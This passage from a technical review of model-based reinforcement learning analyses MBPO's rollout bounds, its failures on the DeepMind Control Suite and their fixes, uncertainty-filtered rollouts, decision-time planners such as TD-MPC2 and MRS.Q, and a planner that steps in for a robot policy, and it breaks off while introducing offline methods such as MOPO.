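The critic makes short rollouts useful for long tasks. A simulated step that earns r and ends in state s′ gives the critic a target of r + γV(s′), where V(s′) accounts for everything after the rollout ends. Without a critic, short rollouts would make the policy shortsighted. For example, an arm that earns nothing until the cup is on the shelf would gain nothing from a single step that moves the cup closer. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the error in a branched rollout's return grows with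 its length, but also gives an example in which the best policy for the shortest branches ignores the future.

Short rollouts can't fully replace a trust region. Even with one-step rollouts, the policy can learn to throw the cup if the model wrongly predicts that throws succeed. A limit on KL(new‖current) would rule out throwing, while MBPO relies on data from the next real throw to correct the model.

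### A bound that favours no model at all

Janner and colleagues analyse branched rollouts using a return Ĵₖ(π′). It counts the reward at step t as if the arm had followed the current policy π in reality until k steps earlier, and then the new policy π′ in the model. A longer rollout therefore replaces real steps under π with simulated steps under π′, the policy being evaluated.

With α for the change of policy and δ for the model's error, as in Theorem 4.1, their Theorem 4.2 comes to

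J(π′) ≥ Ĵₖ(π′) − (2/(1−γ)) × (γᵏα/(1−γ) + 2α + k(δ + 2α))

Lengthening the rollout from k−1 to k steps lowers the first term in the bracket by γᵏ⁻¹α, which is at most α, but raises the last term by δ + 2α. The penalty is therefore always smallest at k = 0, where the model is not used.

The 2α in the last term is the cause. The theorem allows the model's error on the new policy's states to exceed its error on the recorded ones by twice the change of policy. Janner and colleagues' tests of models on later policies had shown slower growth for models with more data, so they replaced the worst case with a straight line:

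δ′ ≈ δ + α × (measured rate of growth)

Here δ′ is the model's error under the new policy. With δ′ in place of the worst case, the bound becomes Theorem 4.3:

J(π′) ≥ Ĵₖ(π′) − (2/(1−γ)) × (γᵏα/(1−γ) + kδ′)

The kth simulated step now lowers the penalty whenever the model's error, δ′, is smaller than γᵏ⁻¹α, where α is the change of policy. A single step is therefore worth simulating if δ′ is smaller than α.

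Suppose α is 0.05, δ is 0.005 and the growth rate is 0.1, so δ′ is 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is as follows.

| Rollout length, k | Part due to the old policy | Part due to the model | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 990 | 2 | 992 |
| 15 | 860 | 30 | 890 |
| 160 | 200 | 320 | 520 |
| 500 | 7 | 1,000 | 1,007 |

The best rollout length is about 160 steps, but the penalty is still 520, and no return can exceed 100. The factor of 2 allows for negative rewards, so rewards between 0 and 1 would halve the penalty to 260. For the full penalty to fall below 10, δ′ would have to be about 0.00006. The theorem therefore supports using the model, but it can't show that a given policy is better.

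This bound could in principle certify an improvement, because its penalty shrinks to zero for a perfect model and long rollouts, whereas the penalty in Theorem 4.1 is larger than any gain the model can predict. However, δ′ is hard to know. The paper's main text defines it over the states that the old policy visits, but the proof in the appendix needs it over the states that the new policy visits, where the arm has no data yet. The straight line gives only a rough estimate of δ′ for the new policy, because Janner and colleagues plotted the model's loss against the KL divergence, while the theorem uses total variation.

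The theorem also doesn't explain why short rollouts should be best. Its proof adds kδ′ at every time step, even early in the task, when fewer than k simulated steps have taken place. If we count only the steps taken, kδ′ becomes δ′γ(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ). Every additional step then lowers the penalty as long as γδ′ is smaller than α, and in the example the best rollout is infinitely long, with a penalty of 198. The best length becomes finite again if the model's error rises with each simulated step, as it does when rollouts drift away from the recorded states. The rollout should then stop roughly where the error of the next step exceeds α. The theorem doesn't account for this rise because it uses a single δ′ for all depths.

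The paper's reviewers raised related doubts. One noted that Janner and colleagues didn't discuss how tight their main bound was. Another found the theory's conclusions useful but somewhat limited for the space the theory took up.

### The results of 2019

The experiments were much more convincing than the theory. Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of tasks, at the full length of 1,000 steps, whereas earlier work on model-based methods had often used shortened versions. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. A hopping robot learned from the equivalent of 14 minutes of movement, and a two-legged walker learned from the equivalent of 40 minutes.

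MBPO makes many more policy updates per real step than SAC usually does, which could have explained why it learns faster. Janner and colleagues therefore ran SAC with as many updates as MBPO but no simulated data. The extra updates made SAC learn only slightly faster, and it was still much slower than MBPO.

They then varied the rollout length on the hopping robot. The best schedule started at one step and rose to 15 during training, but a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate enough to learn from but did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from effectively. One-step rollouts probably do so well because the most useful thing a model adds to the recorded data is a prediction of what a different action would do in a familiar state.

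The policy's returns in the model also correlated highly with its returns in the real environment on the hopping robot, even over rollouts far longer than those used in training. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. Janner and colleagues concluded that a policy trained on short enough rollouts may not exploit the model at all. However, a model that predicts too little reward can also harm the policy search.

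### Failures on a second benchmark

By late 2024, the MBPO paper had about 1,000 citations, but only two studies had reported running the method on the DeepMind Control Suite, another standard collection of tasks with similar robots and the same physics engine. The computing time may have been one reason. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, estimated that one of their comparisons would have taken over 100 days on a graphics card with the original program. They wrote a new version that needed about four days.

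With one-step rollouts, their version of MBPO matched the original results on six Gym tasks. They ran it with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind suite, and by the paper's count it never improved on its random starting policy in six of them. Their follow-up paper reports seven. SAC, which differs only in not using simulated data, learned on the tasks where MBPO failed. ALM, an algorithm that simulates in a compressed internal state, also failed on six of the tasks and did well once they removed the simulated data. DreamerV3, which also learns from simulated experience, does very well on the suite, so the problem doesn't affect every method of this kind.

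On the failing tasks, the models were inaccurate even on their training data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil divided the size of the prediction error by the size of the correct answer. This ratio settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks but stayed above 25% on the failing tasks. For the hopping robot it was above 100%, which is worse than always predicting zero. Neither a trust region nor a shorter rollout could have helped much, because the model was already wrong on the current policy's data and the rollouts were already one step long.

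Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried several other remedies:

- **Less simulated data.** Simulated steps normally make up 95% of each training batch. Lowering the share raised the return, but on a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share did severe damage.
- **Different settings.** They tried 174 combinations of model size, learning rate and similar settings in 441 runs. None worked consistently.
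- **A perfect model.** They replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. The policy now improved on tasks where it had failed, but on four of the six tasks they tested it still didn't consistently learn from fewer steps than SAC.
- **Periodic resets.** Restarting the policy and critic networks from scratch at intervals let MBPO beat plain SAC on two tasks with a four-legged robot. SAC with the same resets did better than MBPO on most tasks.

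The perfect-model test suggests that model error wasn't the only problem. The resets suggest that networks also gradually lose their ability to learn when they train very often on a small amount of real data.

### Two faults in how the model learned

The first study concluded that modern techniques couldn't close the gap between the two benchmarks. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) then found two faults in how the networks learn, and correcting them closed most of the gap.

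One fault is a mismatch of scale. Each network predicts the change in state and the reward together, and rewards in the DeepMind suite lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a network predicts how far the cup moves, typically 20 mm, and a reward of 0 or 1, and that training minimises the squared error. Getting the movement wrong by 10% costs 4, while missing the reward completely costs at most 1. Training therefore improves the movement first and may neglect the reward. (MBPO's actual loss also involves a predicted variance, but the imbalance is similar.)

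To rule out poor exploration as the cause, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained the model on recordings from a successful SAC run. The recorded rewards were well above zero, but the model's predicted rewards still clustered near zero. Since 95% of each batch came from the model, the critic learned that every action earned almost no reward. This gave the policy little signal for improvement, and the real data it collected stayed poor. Normalizing each predicted quantity with its own mean and variance removed the error in the rewards.

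The other fault is predicting the change in state instead of the next state. Predicting the change usually helps, because most quantities change little from one step to the next. But the networks predicted a much larger variance for the standing humanoid than for a Gym walker, so the simulated states were very noisy. Predicting the next state directly reduced this variance.

With both corrections, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks it had failed: a humanoid standing, walking and running, and a four-legged robot walking and running. Neither correction was enough alone. The corrected version also matched the original on the six Gym tasks. It used one-step rollouts and no limit on the policy, so the missing limit can't have been the main cause of these five failures.

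The two tasks that still failed both use the hopping robot. It has a touch sensor whose reading jumps when the foot lands, and a normal distribution, which has only one peak, fits such a jump badly. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor reading, the corrected method matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

### Limiting the model by its error

At any point in training, MBPO gives every rollout the same length k, although the model may be good in one state and poor in another. In *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, Pan, He and colleagues (2020) argue that a limit should depend on the model's error instead. They also object that a penalty for policy change keeps the search near the old policy even when the model is almost perfect.

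Their first theorem contains no reference policy:

J(π′) ≥ Ĵ(π′) − (2/(1−γ)) × (γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …)

Here δₜ is the model's average error at step t over the states and actions that π′ reaches in the model. The theorem has a practical drawback, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, because these errors can be large in long rollouts and nobody can estimate them from recorded data.

They therefore consider a rollout that runs in the model only while the model is reliable, and continues in the real environment from the first state and action where it isn't. If the error never exceeds ε in the reliable region, the penalty is at most

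(2ε/(1−γ)) × (w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …),

where wₜ is the probability that the rollout is still in the model at step t. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 20 for a rollout that never leaves the model and 1.9 for one that leaves within ten steps. No arm can switch from simulation to reality in the middle of a motion, so the algorithm approximates this with a critic that learns from both real and simulated steps.

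The resulting method, masked model-based actor-critic (M2AC), scores each simulated step by how much one network's prediction differs from the combined prediction of the others. It keeps the lowest-scoring half of the steps in one-step rollouts, and a smaller share at each successive step in longer rollouts. It also subtracts a small multiple of the score from the predicted reward.

On four Gym tasks, M2AC and MBPO did about equally well with one-step rollouts. With rollouts of up to 4, 7 or 10 steps, MBPO quickly got worse, while M2AC could improve. When Pan and colleagues added random noise to the robots' actions, M2AC did much better than MBPO in every noisy environment, but on a noisy walking robot it also got worse as the rollouts got longer.

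M2AC ranks the steps in each batch and keeps a fixed share, even if the model is wrong about all of them. MACURA, introduced by Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, instead ends a rollout at the first step where the networks' disagreement exceeds a threshold, or after ten steps. To set the threshold, it finds the level that 95% of the first-step disagreements across all rollouts stay below, averages this level over all rounds so far, and multiplies the average by a factor. The first steps start from recorded states, so their disagreement shows what is normal near the recorded data.

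Their theorem compares the real and simulated rewards of a branch that stays in the reliable region. If the total variation error there is at most 0.01, the penalty for a ten-step branch at γ = 0.99 is about 1.0, while the maximum return over those steps is 9.6. This is one of the few bounds in this area small enough to be useful, but it covers only ten steps, not the whole task. It also requires a limit on the true error, whereas MACURA can only limit disagreement.

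MACURA learned faster than MBPO and M2AC on most Gym tasks, most clearly on Ant and the humanoid, and it often matched or beat SAC's final performance. Part of the gain came from exploration. In the main comparison, MACURA added noise to its actions in the real environment while MBPO and M2AC did not, and MACURA did much worse without the noise.

The factor in the threshold also needs tuning for each task. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note that the values Frauenknecht and colleagues used range from 0.3 to 30. The policy exploited the model when the factor was too large, but training also became unstable when it was too small, which surprised Frauenknecht and colleagues. They suspect that the critic overfits because a strict threshold leaves too narrow a range of simulated data.

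Ni and colleagues also end a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeds a threshold. They remove the cap on rollout length, but never set the threshold above the highest uncertainty found on the recorded steps.

Another approach combines forward rollouts with rollouts that run backwards from a recorded state. In *Dual-Enhanced Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a bound whose model-error term is proportional to the shorter of the two rollout lengths. The bound can't be right in general, because it would include no model error for a 500-step backward rollout with no forward part, however bad the backward model was. Their method often learned faster than MBPO, but they tested it only on five Gym robots, the benchmark on which MBPO already did well.

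### What the filters let through

Filtering by uncertainty should help if the damage comes from a few unreliable predictions. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested this by running M2AC and MACURA on the standing humanoid, where MBPO had failed. Neither did better than a random policy. When they trained the networks with the two corrections, both methods learned.

M2AC would have kept half of the simulated steps however bad they were, and its penalty lowers predicted rewards that are already too low. MACURA could reject every simulated step but still accepted harmful ones, probably because all the networks in the ensemble were trained on the same badly scaled targets and so all predicted rewards near zero.

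Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested only one task and didn't tune either method exhaustively. They also used one-step rollouts, so the test left out MACURA's main purpose, which is to decide how long a rollout should be. The result is still strong evidence that a filter can't make up for a model that has learned the rewards wrongly, but it is weaker evidence about how well filters limit the errors of long rollouts when the model is sound.

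## When does planning at the moment of action beat the policy that guides it?

MBPO's policy acts without the model. Decision-time planners use the model to choose each action, but most current ones also rely on a learned policy. The policy proposes some of the action sequences that the planner compares, and the planner uses the policy's expected return to estimate the return after the plan ends. The agent could therefore skip planning and follow the policy with a small fraction of the computation, so planning is worthwhile only if it chooses better actions.

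### A short plan and a learned value for the rest

Such a planner usually scores a sequence of H actions by adding its discounted predicted rewards to γᴴV̂, where V̂ is the learned value of the predicted final state. A greedy agent instead chooses one action at a time, taking the one that leads to the highest learned value.

Looking further ahead can make value errors less harmful because the difference in return between good and bad choices is usually larger over several steps than over one. At γ = 0.99, an arm that does nothing for one step loses about 1% of its future return, which a small error in the learned values can hide. If it does nothing for three steps, it loses about 3%, which only a larger error can hide.

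TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) is the best-known planner of this kind. It plans three steps ahead in a compressed internal state. It compares 512 action sequences in each of six rounds, 24 of them from the learned policy, and moves its search towards those with high scores. Spieler and Behnke count 9,216 model predictions for each action it takes.

### A bound with three kinds of error

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, bound the loss of such a planner compared with the best possible policy, π*. Their method, LOOP, combines a planner with a value function from a model-free algorithm. The bound is

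J(π*) − J(planner) ≤ (2/(1−γᴴ)) × (C + ε_p/2 + γᴴε_v)

Here ε_v is the largest error of V̂ in any state, measured against the value of the best policy, and ε_p is how far the search falls short of the best plan in the model. C covers model error, and depends on ε_m, the model's largest total variation error for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, C comes to γ(1−γᴴ)ε_m/(1−γ)², and the bound simplifies to

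2γε_m/(1−γ)² + (ε_p + 2γᴴε_v)/(1−γᴴ)

The model term doesn't depend on H. It is twice the simulation lemma's bound for a single policy, as is the bound on the loss from following the model's best policy.

For a greedy agent, Sikchi and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Singh and Yee, which limits the loss to 2γε_v/(1−γ). It has no model term because it assumes that the agent knows what a single action does. At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, with a perfect search, the two limits are

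- 198ε_v for the greedy agent
- 65.3ε_v + 19,800ε_m for the planner.

The planner has the better bound if ε_m is below about 0.0067 times ε_v. If the learned values are off by up to 0.5, the greedy bound is 99, and the planner's is 52.5 when the model misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability at any step. The two bounds are equal at 0.34%. With value errors above about 0.5, the greedy bound exceeds 100 and guarantees nothing. Comparing the bounds does not predict which agent will get more reward.

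### Why replanning at every step weakens the bound

Dividing by 1−γᴴ is correct for an arm that carries out all H planned actions before it plans again. TD-MPC2 and LOOP carry out only the first action, and the bound can fail for them.

Suppose the arm needs three steps to lift the cup into a position worth 45, and it earns nothing on the way. The learned values are correct except that they are 0.25 too high two steps into the lift and 0.25 too low at its end. A three-step planner can start lifting now, which ends in a state with a learned value of 44.75. It can also wait one step and then start, which ends two steps into the lift, at a learned value of 0.99 × 45 + 0.25 = 44.80. Waiting scores higher, and the choice is the same at every later step, so the arm never lifts the cup. It earns 0 instead of 43.7, although the model and the search are perfect and the published bound limits the loss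 to 16.3. An arm that carried out all three planned actions before replanning would have lost only about 0.4.

The performance difference lemma gives a correct bound for replanning. In each state, the chosen action is at most 2C + ε_p + 2γᴴε_v worse than the best one, and summing this loss over all steps divides it by 1−γ instead of 1−γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, the errors are multiplied by the following factors.

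| Steps ahead, H | Value error, whole plan carried out | Value error, replanning every step | Model error, replanning every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 | 19,800 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 194 | 58,800 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 181 | 189,000 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 121 | 782,000 |

With replanning, a three-step plan lowers the value term by only 2%, from 198 to 194, and the break-even model error falls by a factor of 100, to 0.000067 times the value error. Sikchi and colleagues describe the benefit cautiously, as a reduction by a factor of at least γᴴ⁻¹, which is the same 2% at H = 3. The worst case therefore gives almost no reason to plan three steps ahead. If planning helps, it does so because real value errors rarely make waiting look best at every step, and because replanning corrects the model's mistakes with fresh observations.

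*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the published bound for TD-MPC2, measuring the value error against the learned policy's own value, which one can estimate by running that policy. The factor in the bound becomes far larger, about 1.3 million at γ = 0.99 and H = 3, because the bound must also cover the distance between the learned policy and the best one. The break-even figure of 0.0067 doesn't apply to this version.

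### A search can fail in a perfect model

The planner term, ε_p, can grow quickly with the length of the plan. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a chain of states. In each state, one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. A planner that draws 1,000 random sequences of three actions finds the way forward 63% of the time. If the sequences have ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. This happens even though the model and the value function are both perfect, and an agent that followed the value function would always take the forward action.

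This is one reason planners look only a few steps ahead and take some of their candidates from a policy. It also means the policy can matter as much as the model. In the chain, searching ten steps ahead would be easy if the policy usually moved forward and hopeless otherwise.

### When the planner collects the data and the policy sets the values

In TD-MPC2 the planner acts in the real environment, but the value function is trained to evaluate the learned policy. Its training target for an action is the reward plus γ times the learned Q of the action the policy would take next. If the policy prefers an action that the planner never takes, no recorded outcome corrects the Q estimate for that action.

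Suppose the learned policy would throw the cup, and Q wrongly values a throw at 80. The planner never throws the cup because its model predicts that the cup will break. The value of 80 is therefore never corrected, and through the training targets it raises the value of every earlier state from which the policy would throw. A greedy agent would have thrown the cup once and learned from it. Lin and colleagues show the same problem in a small graph. A one-step planner that starts on the left always avoids an overrated end state, so the error remains and misleads the planner when it starts on the right.

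To measure the effect, they compared TD-MPC2's value estimates at the start of an episode with the learned policy's average return over 100 real episodes. The estimates were too high by:

- 15% for a hopping robot that has to stand, with 4 motor commands
- 231% for a trotting dog with 36
- 746% for a sliding humanoid with 61
- 2,159% for the same humanoid running.

The last figure means that the estimate was about 23 times the true return. These percentages are probably so large partly because the policy alone earns very little on these tasks, so the denominator is small. Even so, the planner adds these value estimates to the end of every plan it scores.

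Lin and colleagues also argue that the errors accumulate from one round of training to the next, and support this with an upper bound on the performance gap between planner and policy. At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the bound multiplies the previous gap by about 66 in every round. A growing bound doesn't prove that the gap itself grows, though, and they describe this one as quite loose. Their measurements are better evidence. On the running humanoid, the value error grew almost linearly over two million training steps when the planner looked one step ahead. With three steps, it grew faster at first and then slowed.

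### Limiting the policy or limiting the planner

As a remedy, *TD-M(PC)²* keeps the learned policy within a trust region centred on the planner's recorded behaviour rather than on the previous policy. In principle, the new policy maximises Q subject to a limit on KL(new policy ‖ recorded behaviour). In practice, Lin and colleagues add a term to the policy's training objective that rewards actions the planner was likely to take, which requires fewer than ten lines of code. They switch the term on only once the learned values have passed a threshold, because applying it earlier sometimes kept the agent from finding behaviour worth imitating.

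On 14 tasks with the 61-command humanoid, the limit more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return after two million steps. On seven tasks from the DeepMind suite, the average gain was slight. Three dog tasks improved clearly, but the humanoid tasks did not. Lin and colleagues also trained the policy only to imitate the planner, and this did nearly as well on the two tasks they tried. On those two tasks, the gain seems to come almost entirely from keeping the policy close to the planner, and very little from letting it improve on the planner's actions.

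LOOP deals with the same mismatch by maximising the predicted score under a limit on the KL divergence between the plan and a reference distribution, which mixes the learned policy's proposals with the plan from the previous step. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each action sequence by exp(score/η), so η sets the penalty on divergence, as it does in guided policy search. Sikchi and colleagues then refit a normal distribution to the weighted samples for a fixed number of rounds. Learning on a simulated walker was poor without the limit. The full method learned much faster than SAC, matched MBPO on walking and running robots, and clearly beat MBPO on two manipulation tasks.

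Lin and colleagues object that limiting the planner reduces exploration, and note that LOOP performed worse than the original TD-MPC, which had no such limit. Limiting the policy instead leaves the planner free to search, but the policy may then imitate plans made with an outdated model.

Two successors from September 2026 address that risk. *GEM-MPC* (Serra-Gomez and Moerland, 2026) builds on PO-MPC, an earlier method that trains a policy to choose high-value actions close to those of a learned copy of the planner. It adds another policy that only imitates the planner, and runs a separate search from each policy. The arm follows the plan with the higher score. The policies train on an old plan only if the current value function scores the planner's action at least as highly as the policy's own choices. The share of old plans that passed this test fell quickly below half during training,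 and then to about 20%.

On the humanoid tasks, the method scored 762.5 on average and PO-MPC scored 728.0, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The difference in training time is a firmer result. The method took 9.2 hours to train instead of 14.0, mainly because it doesn't recompute old plans. With only one of its two policies, its score fell to between 605 and 668.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues make three changes to *TD-M(PC)²*. They train the value function on several recorded rewards at a time, lower a plan's final value where the value networks disagree, and make the policy imitate actions from successful episodes more strongly. The average return was higher than with *TD-M(PC)²* on eight of 13 humanoid tasks and lower on the other five. It rose from 98 to 387 on the harder balancing task, though with a standard deviation of 255 across training runs, and fell from 821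 to 635 on the harder sitting task. On the wrench-and-nut task, their real arm succeeded in 23 of 31 trials with the nut size used in training, compared with 19 of 31 for the older method, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Lowering the values instead

Chang and colleagues chose a different remedy after an experiment that separated the effect of planning from that of model accuracy. They added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, a method with a similar architecture that learns a model only to obtain a useful internal representation and normally doesn't plan with it. On 17 simulated robot tasks, planning helped TD-MPC2 on 12 and hurt MR.Q on 16, although the two models were about equally accurate.

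Adding the planner to MR.Q also made MR.Q's value estimates too high on nearly every task. TD-MPC2 overestimated less, but its estimates were too high on exactly the five tasks where it did better without planning. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Chang and colleagues compared the estimates with the returns the planner earned, so their results show that the estimates were too high for the planner as well.

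The new method, MRS.Q, trains ten value networks and always uses the lowest of their estimates, both in training and when scoring plans. If the networks' errors were independent, the lowest estimate would average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, which offsets a search's tendency to choose overrated plans. The table gives average scores over ten training runs. Each column has its own scale.

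| Method | Planner | OpenAI Gym | DeepMind suite | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| *TD-M(PC)²* | yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q clearly beats MR.Q on the humanoid tasks. Its lead on Gym is within the uncertainty, and it doesn't beat MR.Q on the DeepMind suite. The comparison doesn't isolate the planner, because MRS.Q also has ten value networks and MR.Q has two. When MRS.Q was cut to two networks, its score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands. When it kept ten networks but scored plans by their average instead of their minimum, its score fell by 0.33 on Gym and 0.19 on the humanoid with hands.

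Chang and colleagues also argue against training the policy to imitate the planner. During training, the planner's actions in the same situation changed much more than the policy's did, so a policy that imitates the planner has to learn from targets that keep changing. MRS.Q outscored *TD-M(PC)²* on all four benchmarks after one million steps. However, BMPC, a successor of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns by imitating the planner, scored highest on the DeepMind suite, at 0.86.

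### Taking the planner away

To see what planning contributes, one can train an agent with its planner and then let the learned policy act alone. When Spieler and Behnke did this with TD-MPC2, the average return fell from 657 to 367 on tasks from the DeepMind suite and from 761 to 224 on humanoid tasks. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the success rate fell from 67% to 38%.

These large drops show how much TD-MPC2 depends on its planner, but they are weaker evidence that an agent needs one. TD-MPC2's policy never collects the training data, so nothing corrects its mistakes. MR.Q's policy, which has to act without a planner, outscored TD-MPC2 with its planner on three of the four benchmarks in the table.

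With BMPC, the planner mattered much less. On three of six tasks with camera images, BMPC's policy alone matched or beat BMPC with its planner, and the largest drop in return without the planner was from 709 to 625. Spieler and Behnke's own planner, Dream-MPC, improved on BMPC's policy in only some tasks. It raised the return of a running humanoid from 458 to 531 and doubled the return on a reaching task, but success at pressing a button fell from 100% to 67%, which would fit one failed training run out of three.

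### A planner that steps in when the policy is failing

All these agents trained their policy and planner together, so neither is a fair stand-in for the other. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test. They left a finished robot policy unchanged and added a planner that takes over only when the policy seems to be failing. The policy, π₀.₅, is a large model that turns camera images and a written command into motor commands. It normally succeeds 98% of the time on the ten simulated kitchen tasks they used, so they varied the starting positions of the arm and the objects until its success rate fell to 72.6%.

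Each task had 200 recorded runs of the policy, labeled only as successes or failures. Five value networks trained on these runs estimate how close the policy is to completing the task from a given state. A model that predicts the next state was trained on the same runs, plus a total of 53 minutes of human demonstrations across all ten tasks.

The value estimate has two uses. While the policy acts, a monitor averages the estimate over the five networks and the last three steps, and triggers the planner if progress looks too poor. The planner then works as follows:

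1. Ask the policy once for its next ten actions.
2. Draw variations of this sequence, using only the patterns of variation that are common in the recorded actions.
3. Predict the result of each variation in the model, and add up the value estimates over the ten predicted states.
4. Refit the search to the best sequences and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Carry out the first five actions of the best sequence, then return control to the policy unless progress still looks poor.

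The planner looks only for a state from which the policy will finish the task, so the value function needs to be accurate just for the policy that produced the data. The search also starts from that policy's action.

Crosby and colleagues ran 300 pairs of trials per task. Both trials in a pair had the same starting positions and random seed, so they were identical until the planner first stepped in. Across all 3,000 pairs, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. It succeeded in 369 trials that the policy alone failed and failed in 102 that the policy alone completed.

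The monitor triggered on 94% of the trials that were going to fail and on 16% of those that were going to succeed. These rates imply that, when it intervened, the planner rescued about 48% of the trials that would have failed and caused failure in about 29% of those that would have succeeded. If both rates held for any mix of trials, intervening would raise the success rate only when the policy had at least a 38% chance of failing, so always planning would lower the success rate of a policy that succeeds three times out of four.

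### Where it helped and where it didn't

The largest gain, 27 points, came on a task in which the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The policy often opened the wrong drawer and then went on to a different task. The planner turned 86 of the policy's failures into successes and only 5 of its successes into failures.

Planning slightly lowered success on one task, putting a wine bottle on top of the cabinet, from 80.3% to 79.3%. It succeeded in 9 trials where the policy alone failed, and failed in 12 where the policy alone succeeded. A difference of three trials is within chance, but the mechanism is clearly model exploitation, because the model predicted successful grasps of the thin bottle that didn't happen, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. On another task with the same bottle, where the policy failed more often, planning still raised success by 20.7 percentage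 points.

Crosby and colleagues ran the comparisons that needed more computation on four of the ten tasks, where the original policy succeeded 65.2% of the time.

| Method | Success on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 65.2% |
| TD3+BC, a replacement policy trained on the recorded runs | 39.6% |
| IQL, another replacement policy trained on the recorded runs | 42.2% |
| LatentSafe, which steps in with a learned fallback policy | 59.2% |
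| The planner with generic smooth noise as its proposals | 76.2% |
| The original policy, retrained on its own successes | 78.2% |
| The planner | 80.9% |

Both replacement policies did far worse than the original because they discarded what it had learned, and its recordings contain few alternative actions to learn from. LatentSafe learned to keep the robot in states from which it could still succeed, which helps little once the robot has gone off course. When the task was to put the bottle on a rack, LatentSafe turned 7 failures into successes and 80 successes into failures.

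Drawing proposals from smooth random noise lowered success by 4.7 points. The noise gives plausible-looking motions but doesn't capture which joint movements go together in the recorded actions. The value estimate mattered more. When Crosby and colleagues replaced it with one that predicts how far along a run is, success fell by 13.1 points, to 67.8%, and the planner turned about three times as many successful trials into failures. Using one value network instead of five lowered success by 8.3 points.

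Retraining the policy on its successes came close to the planner's result but required access to the model's 3.3 billion parameters. Adding the planner to the retrained policy raised success only from 78.2% to 79.8%. Success rose from 81.0% to 95.3% on the drawer task but fell from 75.3% to 66.0% on a task that also required putting a bowl in the drawer. The monitor still detected failures on that task about as well as before, so the planner's corrections caused the drop.

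Planning helped more when the starting positions were harder. With 50% more variation in the arm's starting position, the policy's success rate fell to 44.5%, and planning raised it to 62.5%. With 50% more variation in the objects' positions, planning raised the success rate from 62.5% to 74.0%. The value function and the model stayed the same in both tests, which suggests that they are useful somewhat beyond the conditions of their training data.

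### On a real arm

Crosby and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that had 30 seconds to open a lunchbox with a soft cloth lid. The policy had learned from 105 demonstrations, all from the same starting position. When they turned the arm by up to 9 degrees at the start, the policy alone succeeded in 40% of 120 trials. They then trained the value function and the model on those trials, the demonstrations, and 45 minutes of other recorded movement. With the planner, the arm succeeded in 60% of 50 trials.

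These trials were not paired, and the smaller sample leaves the size of the gain uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 4 to 36 points. The monitor stayed inactive in 16 of the 50 trials, and all 16 succeeded. It triggered in the other 34, of which 14 succeeded. Every failure therefore came after the planner had stepped in, so better corrections would help more than better detection on this task.

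Planning took 108 milliseconds each time, less than the 180 milliseconds the policy needs to choose its own actions. Even so, the arm carried out 20% fewer steps within the 30-second limit because of the extra computing.

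## What changes when no new data can be collected?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent has only a fixed set of recordings, so it can't correct its model by running the new policy and learning from its failures. Suppose an engineer has last year's recordings from a robot arm and can't try anything on the arm until the finished policy is deployed. If the search exploits an error in the model, nobody finds out until then, so the limit on the search has to prevent such exploitation.

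Limiting the size of each update is not enough here, because many small updates can still take the policy far from the one that collected the data. New data would reset this distance to zero, but with a fixed dataset it can keep growing. The survey by Luo and colleagues gives a bound on the error in predicted return, and one term of the bound depends on this distance. At γ = 0.99, keeping that term below 10 requires a KL divergence between the two policies of less than about 10⁻⁷ in every state, even if the model has no error on the data. Two methods from 2020 therefore limit the search by the model's uncertainty instead of by this distance.

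### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact formula for how much the model overestimates a policy π′:

Ĵ(π′) − J(π′) = (γ/(1−γ)) × the average of g over the states and actions that π′ visits in the model

Here g is E_P̂[V(s′)] − E_P[V(s′)], and V is the real value under π′. This formula averages over the states that the policy visits in the model, whereas the earlier exact formula for this gap averages over the states it visits in reality. A computer can generate the model's states without moving the arm.

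Nobody knows V, but it lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The error g is therefore at most d/(1−γ), where d is the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. If u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty that is never smaller than d, then

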